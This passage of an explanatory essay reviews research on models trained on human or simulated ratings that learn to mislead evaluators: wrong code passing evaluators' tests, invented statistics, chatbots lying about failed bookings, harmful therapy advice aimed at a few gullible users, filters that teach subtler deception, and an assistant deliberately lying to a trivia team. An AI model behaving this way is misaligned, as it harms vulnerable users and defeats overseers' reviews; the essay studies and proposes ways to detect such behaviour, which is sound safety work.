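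Then 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared each model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
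|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from similar judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward from chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column shows the false positive rate, which the researchers measured only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY (with the first reward model) and 18.3 percentage points on programming, which are the paper's headline figures. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong output.

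Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, did worse after the model was trained. When the researchers trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

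Training made the models better at the things evaluators check. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator tried, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing. On QuALITY, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through.

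The third kind of exploit in the table defeats the usual defence. Wen and colleagues point out that developers normally catch a bad model by reading a few of its outputs, but outputs that fool other people can fool developers too.

### What the training code showed

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. A team that had planned to build on the work read its code and found that the training had withheld much of the information it needed:

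- On QuALITY, the reward models saw the question, both answers and the argument but never the passage. They couldn't tell whether an answer was right, only whether the argument sounded right.
- The model in training saw just the first part of each passage, cut to 482 tokens. The team asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the cut ones no longer settled the question.
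- On programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The team first reproduced the original training result on QuALITY, in which accuracy fell while the reward rose, using the reward model trained on chat preferences. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read text of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 36% to about 70%. In a further run, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer well, but the original exploit seems to have also depended on the older model or its instructions.

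The team didn't repeat the human study, and they didn't retrain the programming model or the model that had learned from similar judgements. Each training run took eight expensive processors about three days. They accept that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people, and one of them worked on the study by Williams and colleagues. They object that the experiment doesn't show how often this happens under realistic conditions.

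The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because a person with a few minutes can't check a long article and a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of such a person. They added that many companies truncate long texts in training for lack of computing power, and that they never instructed or rewarded their models to deceive anyone. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but grant that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

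The reply is reasonable about the reward model, because a time-pressed judge is realistic, but it is less convincing about the agent. An agent that can't see the text it has to answer questions about has little choice but to bluff, and most developers would treat the lack of access as a fault in their system. So the experiment is poor evidence about how often normal training produces misleading answers.

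The human results are more reliable. Real people accepted the wrong answers more often, and nothing in the code changes that. This shows that an exploit of a human model can transfer to people who are trying hard to catch it.

The team also found that, in their reproduction, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published model from before reinforcement learning already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original researchers hadn't known. An evaluator judging a single answer would see only a letter with a persuasive argument, but counting the letters would have quickly shown that the model wasn't basing its answers on the questions. An exploit can look like success in every individual record and still be obvious in the total, at least when it is as repetitive as this one.

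### When the outcome is real

The four-step argument leaves out what happens after the judge gives its score. When only the judge is simulated, the outcome still affects real people. For example, code that passes the reviewer's tests may crash when somebody uses it.

A study of shopping advice shows how much difference the consequences can make. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers had to ask the chatbot about the products' features because they couldn't see them. Half used a model trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and half used one trained on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out. The real shoppers rated the service before and after they learned whether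 the product met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The benefit is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable product, the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Before shoppers knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots about equally, though one harmed them on average. At that point, live judges were no better at detecting the harm than a fixed model would be. Once shoppers knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point, and a developer could also have seen the difference in the returns.

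That is good evidence for the reply, but the study made things easy for the shoppers. The researchers told them whether the product met a clear-cut requirement, such as a television having 8K resolution. With advice about a career or a marriage, nobody reveals the right answer, so the difficulties with noticing, blaming and reporting all return.

### Asking the simulated customer again later

The other reply is that a human model can give a later verdict too. This is the idea behind Liang and colleagues' training method, which they call hindsight simulation:

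1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A separate language model, the world model, works out what happens next, for example whether the television has the right resolution.
4. The simulated customer rates the service knowing that outcome.

The reason for expecting this to work is a difference between two ways of predicting the customer's benefit. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and EU(s, z) the benefit the customer can expect from acting on z in that world. An immediate rating reflects

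$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

where b is the customer's belief about the world. The conversation shaped that belief, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making the customer believe something false. A later rating reflects

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{\,s \sim P^{W}}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

where P^W is the world model's belief. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's instructions, nothing the chatbot writes can change P^W. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome, even when the world model is inaccurate.

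In training, a 70-billion-parameter model simulated both the customer and the world. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of those on offer did. With later ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no television on the list met the requirement.

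A developer could use the same comparison as a test by scoring a batch of highly rated conversations twice, first as they stand and then with the simulated outcome added to each. A large drop would suggest that the chatbot had earned its score by raising false hopes. In the human study, the score fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and did not fall for the other chatbot.

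The protection is narrower than "no incentive to distort" suggests. The chatbot can't change the world model's predictions, but it can steer customers towards purchases that the world model wrongly predicts will go well. If the world model overrates extended warranties, training will reward a chatbot that sells them, and both the early and the late rating will be high. The shopping experiment left little room for this because the outcome depended mostly on a list of features. Liang and colleagues say that asking a world model simple questions may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

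Whatever the agent did to a person can also affect that person's later verdict. If a simulated Bob has come to believe in conspiracy theories by the end of the conversation, telling him how his life went afterwards may only lead him to blame the conspirators. The developer also sees only the consequences they choose to simulate, so unless they simulate what happened to the other diners, Dragan's customer will still be delighted with the table.

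## Exploits that appear only with a few users

Most of the exploits described so far left a trace because the agent repeated them. An agent that can tell its users apart may use an exploit with only a few of them and treat everyone else well. Williams and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration in November 2024. Besides the simulated assistant that lied about failed bookings, they trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users' ratings. Only 2% of those users would reward harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving properly with the vast majority of the others.

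### Four simulated settings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four settings. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never received the same one twice.

A language model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied KTO, a training algorithm that makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO suits user feedback because it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

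| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit the user wanted to keep, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user taking the risk, and then enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
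| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the risk conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme.

The researchers acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out well. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen with real users.

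### Two users in a hundred

In the first runs, every user was "gameable", meaning that an agent could win their approval by harmful means. This is least plausible for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to keep drinking, so the researchers mixed two kinds of therapy user. They told the rating model that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and that the other kind of user wanted it to advise against overspending.

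Instead of those instructions, the chatbot received notes about each user, like those an assistant with a memory feature might keep. The notes hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

To illustrate the result, the researchers wrote two nearly identical versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and asks the chatbot for help. One is receptive to feedback about his anger, and the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes. The other believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, and the chatbot told him that his staff were incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

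A short calculation shows when this kind of targeting pays. Let q be the probability, given everything the chatbot can see, that a user is gameable. A harmful reply gains G in rating if the user is gameable and loses L if not. It raises the expected rating when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{L}{G}$$

If G and L are equal, harm raises the chatbot's expected rating only when the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a cue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Training that maximises ratings therefore favours harm only where the cues are strong, which keeps the harm rare and hard to find.

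The cue that identifies gameable users can be unrelated to vulnerability. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the hints about gullibility with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the hints.

In another version, the two kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by continuing the conversation. It often guessed wrong, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Poor targeting like this makes a failure much easier to detect, because nearly half of all conversations were harmful and a reviewer would probably find one in the first two or three. The researchers expect the two percentages to change with the share of gameable users. The inequality above suggests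 that a chatbot unsure of its user would be more cautious if only 2% were gameable.

### Why paid annotators are harder to target

An agent usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it therefore can't exploit one person's weaknesses, only weaknesses common enough to raise its average rating across all the annotators. In the inequality, q stays at the base rate. If 2% of annotators would reward a harmful reply, and the gain and loss in rating are equal, the reply lowers its average rating, and training discourages it.

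An exploit that survives this kind of training must work on many raters, so it should turn up in many transcripts. A developer will find examples easily, but they may fool the developer too.

The exception is an annotator who chats with the model before rating it, because the conversation reveals something about the annotator. Developers have collected ratings this way, and Williams and colleagues consider this method closer to their own set-up.

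The concern about targeting particular users has also been extended to LLM judges, but it needs a qualification there. If one frozen judge rates everything, the agent can learn that judge's quirks. The resulting exploit need not depend on the user, however, so it is likely to appear throughout the logs, where replay and pattern counts can find it. A human model that plays many different users brings the problem back, because the agent can again target only some of them.

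### What the benchmarks showed

The researchers tested their trained chatbots on three public benchmarks, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how far a user's hints shift the model's answers to quiz questions. The other measures how far remarks such as "I wrote this" change the model's feedback on a piece of work. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

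| Chatbot | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risk advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

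The therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the untrained one. The booking chatbot did too, although it had learned to lie about every kind of booking it handled. The chatbot that nudged people towards risks looked safer than it had before training.

The chatbots' harmful behaviour spread beyond the situations they were trained on, so narrow learning probably doesn't explain why the benchmarks failed to detect it. Chatbots carried the behaviour to new topics within the same setting, and the one trained on risk advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to that setting. The benchmarks contained few of the cues that set off the harm, with no failed bookings to lie about and no notes describing a gullible user.

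The row for safety data is the most worrying. Examples of good behaviour made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. They hardly reduced the harm to therapy users, but the chatbot scored better on all three tests than it had before training. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the added examples had worked.

### How averages hide a small group

A benchmark that included gameable users in realistic numbers could still miss the problem. Suppose that, before training, a chatbot gives 3% of all its users a harmful reply. After training it harms every gameable user, who are 2% of the total, but only 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is then

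$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.005 \approx 0.025$$

The average has fallen from 3% to 2.5%, although gameable users' risk has gone from 3% to certainty.

Live ratings are diluted in the same way. Suppose the thumbs-up rate rises from 80% to 100% among gameable users and stays at 80% among everyone else, so that the overall rate rises to 80.4%. A developer would need about 155,000 users in each arm of an A/B test to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, roughly 25 times as many as for the two-point rise in the earlier example. The change would also look like an improvement. If the developer knew which users were gameable, a few dozen of them in each arm would be enough.

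*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of monitoring because clicks, retention and task completion measure whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether it supports the user's goals, such as being able to verify what the system says.

### How many transcripts to read

Reading conversations avoids the averaging, because a single harmful reply is visible however good the rest are. Suppose a share p of conversations is harmful and a reviewer recognises a share s of the harmful ones. The number of random transcripts that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one is

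$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - ps)}$$

rounded up. If 2% of conversations are harmful and the reviewer recognises all of them, n is 149. If the reviewer recognises only half, n is 299. For small rates, n is close to 3 divided by ps, so a tenfold drop in either the harm rate or the reviewer's skill needs about ten times the reading.

| Harmful conversations | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises a tenth |
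|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 | 14,978 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 29,956 | 149,786 |

The first row applies if the failure affects 2% of users in every conversation they have. Real users ask an assistant for many things, and if only one in ten of a gameable user's conversations gives the agent a chance to exploit them, the second row applies. The transcripts should also come from different users, because 149 conversations with 15 people are weak evidence about the other gameable users.

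Catching one case may not be enough, either, because a reviewer who sees a single bad reply may put it down to chance. At the 2% rate, seeing at least three takes 313 transcripts. False alarms also make the real cases harder to identify. If the reviewer who recognises half of the harmful replies also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, 299 transcripts will produce about three correct flags and three mistaken ones.

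Recognising even half may be optimistic, because some replies are harmful only to certain users. Williams and colleagues measured harm with an LLM judge. In milder settings, such as overeating and overspending, it didn't count encouragement as harmful unless it also saw a note that the user was gullible. Real transcripts don't include such notes, and the researchers estimate that without them the judge could have labelled at most about 85% of the therapy conversations harmful, even if the chatbot had behaved harmfully in all of them.

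### When a filter teaches subtlety

An LLM judge can read far more transcripts than a person can, so the researchers used one during training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations users had rated highly and removed any it considered harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

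The judge was good at recognising overt harm. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than average, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases. In the booking and risk settings, harmful conversations often got through because the nudging was subtler. This surprised the researchers, since the judge could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

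With the filter in place, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk people out of booking instead. In one example, a user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring, and the ticket search failed. The chatbot trained without a filter invented dates and a $50 price. The one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer before buying a pass.

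The filter also made live detection harder, because it removed invented tickets but encouraged a failure that leaves almost no trace. A customer with an invented ticket will probably find out at the door and may complain, while one who stays at home because of the subtitles never learns that the search failed.

A judge that has filtered the training data is a poor choice for checking the finished model, because it has already failed to detect the behaviour that got through. A developer should keep at least one detector out of training.

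LLM judges can also err in the other direction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared a model's revised answers with and without a user's feedback. The revisions based on feedback fixed the intended problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only because of the feedback, LLM judges often preferred the worse answer. Replacing users' ratings with an LLM judge would remove an opportunity for manipulation but also discard information that only the user has.

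### Looking at the reasoning

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained chatbots a hidden scratchpad for planning replies. In one booking example, the chatbot trained without a filter planned to leave out the error because mentioning it would not be helpful, so a reviewer searching for "error" would have found the problem at once. The chatbot trained with a filter wrote about the user's fear of monkeys in Bali and planned to suggest other dates or destinations, without mentioning the failed search.

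The therapy chatbot's notes were of limited use. Some openly cited a user's dependence as a reason for the advice, but most presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers needed a very insistent prompt to get more than vague justifications, and they had not trained the chatbot to use a scratchpad, so the notes may not reflect what produced the reply.

### Users with labels and users without

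Simulated users make it easy to find a targeted exploit because the developer knows which type each one is. In the therapy results, the average barely changes, but splitting the results by type shows a stark difference. A developer can also replay a conversation and change only the notes about the user. In one such check, someone who had never tried methamphetamine asked whether to use it. The chatbot advised strongly against it, but recommended it when the notes described the user as depending on its guidance and taking its words as absolute truth.

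The labels cover only the weaknesses built into the simulation. A developer who tests only gullible and independent users won't find an exploit that depends on loneliness or a favourite colour. Testing 100 traits one at a time takes 100 comparisons, but testing every pair takes another 4,950.

Pairs of this kind will also reveal differences in models not trained on user ratings. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared the answers that two openly available models gave to users of different identities in five applications, including medical advice. Both models adjusted their answers to the user's ethnicity and gender in all five. In some applications, they gave Black and white users, or women and men, different answers to over half of the questions. Not every difference is an exploit, or even a fault, so a developer needs a way to tell which answer is worse.

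Exploits that appear only with a few users are easier to detect when the questions have known answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study that put short user biographies before quiz questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. The correct answers didn't depend on the user, so the drop in accuracy was a failure.

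Among real people, every weakness that matters is present, including those nobody has thought of, but the people who have them aren't labelled and may not complain. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. They think this kind of training could explain the behaviour of one company's chatbot, but the published conversations aren't enough to establish that.

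### Replaying real conversations before a release

A developer can combine the two by taking conversations that real people had with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. The new model sees the real users' words, including any cues they contain, but nobody receives its reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had led the 2024 experiments.

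For each release, the researchers replayed random conversations up to a user's message, had the candidate model reply, and used a language model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release they ran the same check on real traffic. Where the real rate had changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

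Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests than traditional ones. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real traffic and a similar share of replayed conversations. This matters for targeting because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test is treating evaluators as another group of users.

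The method's largest error came from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but real traffic contained 35.2. At the predicted rate, a replay of 100,000 conversations would have had an 18% chance of containing no cases. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they say they have since addressed.

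Before the GPT-5.4 release, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would reach a rate of about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, and their audit afterwards found none that did. But that rate is still 30 conversations per million. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, even with a perfect reviewer.

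The researchers suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 0.02% of conversations are harmful, and that a classifier flags 5% of all conversations, including 80% of the harmful ones. The harm rate in the flagged group is 0.32%, so a sample of 935 transcripts from it has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful conversation, whereas a random sample of all conversations would need 14,978. This reduction depends on knowing roughly which users are at risk, and would be lost if the exploit depended on a cue like a user's favourite colour.

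Another approach is to extrapolate from test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a particular bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as they add queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The developer has to name the behaviour in advance, and the forecast is unlikely to hold if no test queries resemble those of the users the model targets.

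OpenAI's replays have gaps that may matter for vulnerable people. They leave out Temporary Chats, which someone with an embarrassing problem might well prefer, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. They also stop after one reply. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but a model that identifies gameable users by continuing the conversation, as the therapy chatbot did when the opening messages were identical, could behave well in that first reply.

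## Testing the model's verdicts on people the agent has not influenced

In OpenAI's replays, a language model decided which replies counted as misbehaviour. A developer can also show an agent's outputs to people and see whether they agree with the program. The best people to ask are fresh judges, who have had no contact with the agent, because their verdicts come closest to H, the uninfluenced verdict. The human model gives a cheap verdict on every output, and the fresh judges give a few expensive ones to check it against:

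1. Take a random sample from a batch of outputs that earned high scores from the human model.
2. Recruit people who have had no contact with the agent, and hide the scores from them.
3. Show them each output along with the original request, and ask the question that the human model answered.
4. Compare their approval rate with the human model's.
5. If live judges rated the same outputs, compare the fresh verdicts with theirs too.

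The second step is difficult for a product as popular as ChatGPT, because the developer would struggle to find anyone who had never talked to it. The developer may instead have to use judges who have never discussed the particular matter with the agent, though long use may still have led them to prefer its style.

In the third step, the developer has to decide how much of the agent's own wording to show the fresh judges, since reading a persuasive argument will influence them somewhat. One solution is to show half of them the answer with the agent's argument and the other half the answer alone. A sound argument should raise approval of a right answer, so the warning sign is an argument that also raises approval of wrong ones.

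### How to read the comparison

| Who approved | Fresh judges | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | Reject | A model-only error, or hurried fresh judges |
| Human model | Approve | Good work, or an error that people share |
| Live judges | Reject | Manipulation, or a user who knew something the fresh judges didn't |
| Live judges | Approve | Good work, a shared error, or manipulation that also works on readers |

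This check is most useful for errors that only the model makes, because people the agent has not influenced will reject them. Detecting manipulation also requires ratings from the live users. If users were delighted with advice that strangers find alarming, the agent may have changed what the users wanted, or the users may have had good reasons for liking it that never appeared in the conversation.

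Agreement between the program and fresh judges is harder to interpret. Adding fresh judges makes their approval rate a more precise estimate of H, but not of V, the real value of the outcome. If people make the same mistake as the program, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, adding more judges won't reveal it.

### How many verdicts the check needs

The human model can score the whole batch, so the developer knows its approval rate exactly and only has to estimate the fresh judges' rate. Let p₀ be the human model's approval rate and p₁ the fresh judges'. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of verdicts is

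$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

If the human model approves 90% of the batch, this gives:

| Fresh judges approve | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | about 1,860 |
| 89% | about 7,250 |

At about a dollar per verdict, detecting a ten-point gap costs less than a hundred dollars, and detecting a one-point gap costs thousands. An exploit that the agent uses on only 2% of users can widen the gap by at most two points, so detecting it requires a sample near the large end of the table.

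The formula treats the verdicts as independent, but one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other because some people are stricter than others. If each judge rates m outputs and the correlation between verdicts from the same judge is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten outputs per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 86 verdicts to about 163.

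The formula also assumes that the human model would match people if there were no exploit, which was not true of Zhou and colleagues' simulated users. To allow for this, the developer can have fresh judges rate a second batch of outputs, produced before the agent was trained. If these judges approve 90% of the old outputs and 80% of the new ones, while the human model approves 90% of both, detecting the change takes about 200 verdicts on each batch.

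Sending the judges only the highest-scoring outputs helps find exploits, which are likely to be most common there, but it gives a poor measure of the gap. Some outputs reach the top partly through luck in the scoring, so people will on average rate them lower than the model did, even if the agent has exploited nothing. A developer who samples this way should select the comparison batch in the same way.

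*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents use shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, shows how much the choice of cases matters. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled the agents' runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. The researchers then collected 31 human labels, mainly for difficult cases. The two judges had agreed on 23 of these cases, and the human label matched theirs in 18 (78%). The researchers describe this as a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. Even as an estimate for similarly difficult cases, the 78% is imprecise, because 23 labels give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 90%.

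### Do exploits transfer to people?

Computer vision researchers asked this question first. An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered image, designed to make a classifier err. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They also blurred the classifiers' input to imitate the human eye. Then 38 people saw images for about 63 milliseconds each and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

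The alterations influenced the viewers' choices. Any added noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the alteration upside down to some images. In other trials neither choice was correct, to test whether the alteration could steer people towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers kept the alterations small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the animal correctly, so the effect is on hurried people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a later study, also found that such changes can alter what people see, though they affect machines far more.

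In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan fitted neural networks to people's choices in simple games, trained an adversary against those networks, and found that it could also steer real players' choices.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied the idea to teams. They recruited 75 university students in 25 teams of three to play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. Each round, the players answered alone, discussed their answers and the assistant's, and divided points among the four according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to correct answers, then saw which answer was right.

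For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It lied in rounds where the player who had been most accurate so far was wrong, and it backed that player's answer so that the lie had a trusted teammate's support.

Lying too often would have cost the assistant its influence, so it planned its lies using a model of how people's trust changes. The researchers tried two such models. One came from psychology and treated trust as a random quantity with the average

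$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w_s and w_f are the weights people give them. With both weights at 1, an assistant with nine right answers and one wrong has an average trust of 0.83. One lie lowers it to 0.77, and three lower it to 0.67. The researchers then rescaled the figures so that each player's trust in all the others added up to 1. The second model was a small neural network that learned from the players' own behaviour.

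The attack planned with the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The attack planned with the psychological model also lowered the scores of its 12 teams, but the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The neural network had also predicted the players' allocations more accurately, which suggests that a more accurate model of people makes manipulating them more effective.

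Tiredness or a change in the questions could account for part of the drop, because the researchers compared each attack with earlier rounds and no team played all 25 rounds without an attack. The attacks were also deliberate, so the experiment shows that an agent can use a program's model of people to harm real people, but not how often ordinary training would produce an agent that does.

The attacks did show in the teams' behavior, as they gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers, most clearly under the more harmful attack. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the players' distrust came too late, after significant harm. The players also had an advantage over most users, since they saw the right answer after every round.

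### How transfer weakens the check

An exploit that transfers to people is one that fresh judges are likely to miss. Let e be the share of outputs that exploit the human model, and t the share of those exploits that also fool fresh judges. If the human model and the judges agree about everything else, the gap between their approval rates is

$$p_0 - p_1 = e\,(1 - t)$$

Suppose the human model approves 90% of a batch of outputs, and a tenth of the batch are exploits, all of which it approves. If none of the exploits fools people, their approval rate will be ten points lower than the model's, and 86 human verdicts will usually reveal the gap. If 80% of the exploits fool people, the gap shrinks to two points and the developer needs about 1,860 verdicts. If all of them do, there is no gap to detect, however many verdicts the developer collects. The test is therefore worst at detecting the exploits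 most likely to deceive customers.

But transfer also makes an exploit found offline more useful as a warning. The developer can show it to fresh judges, mixed with honest outputs, and see how many accept it. Fifty verdicts are enough to estimate t to within about 14 percentage points. This takes much less effort than searching for exploits with people, and it exposes them to one known trick instead of thousands of unknown ones. If many people fall for it, the developer has found a human weakness and can check live conversations for the same pattern. The developer should also give later judges more time, or information about how things turned out, since judges working under the original conditions will keep approving the same exploit.

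### Can a simulated user replace a fresh judge?

If simulated users had the same weaknesses as people, a developer could test for transfer without recruiting anybody. Developers have made simulated users that are hard to tell from real ones. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents using 109 real sessions between programmers and an AI agent. For each session, an LLM plays the original programmer. It has a summary of what that person wanted and when they stepped in, and after each of the agent's turns it either says something or stays silent.

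Four annotators then looked at pairs of sessions, one with the real programmer and one with the simulated one, and guessed which was real. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Wu and colleagues conclude that people could not reliably tell the two apart, but the interval is consistent with annotators being right almost 60% of the time. It is probably also too narrow, because it treats two judgements of the same pair as independent, and there were only 156 pairs.

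The other recent result is less favorable to simulated users. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) simulated customers of a shopping assistant and of an education company's support agent. Two annotators rated how human the customers' messages sounded on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 meant "somewhat human-like" with occasional awkwardness. The simulators' averages ranged from 1.92 to 2.26. An LLM judge had rated the same kinds of messages as consistent with the customer's profile, goal and knowledge more than 92% of the time, so staying in character was much easier for the simulators than sounding human.

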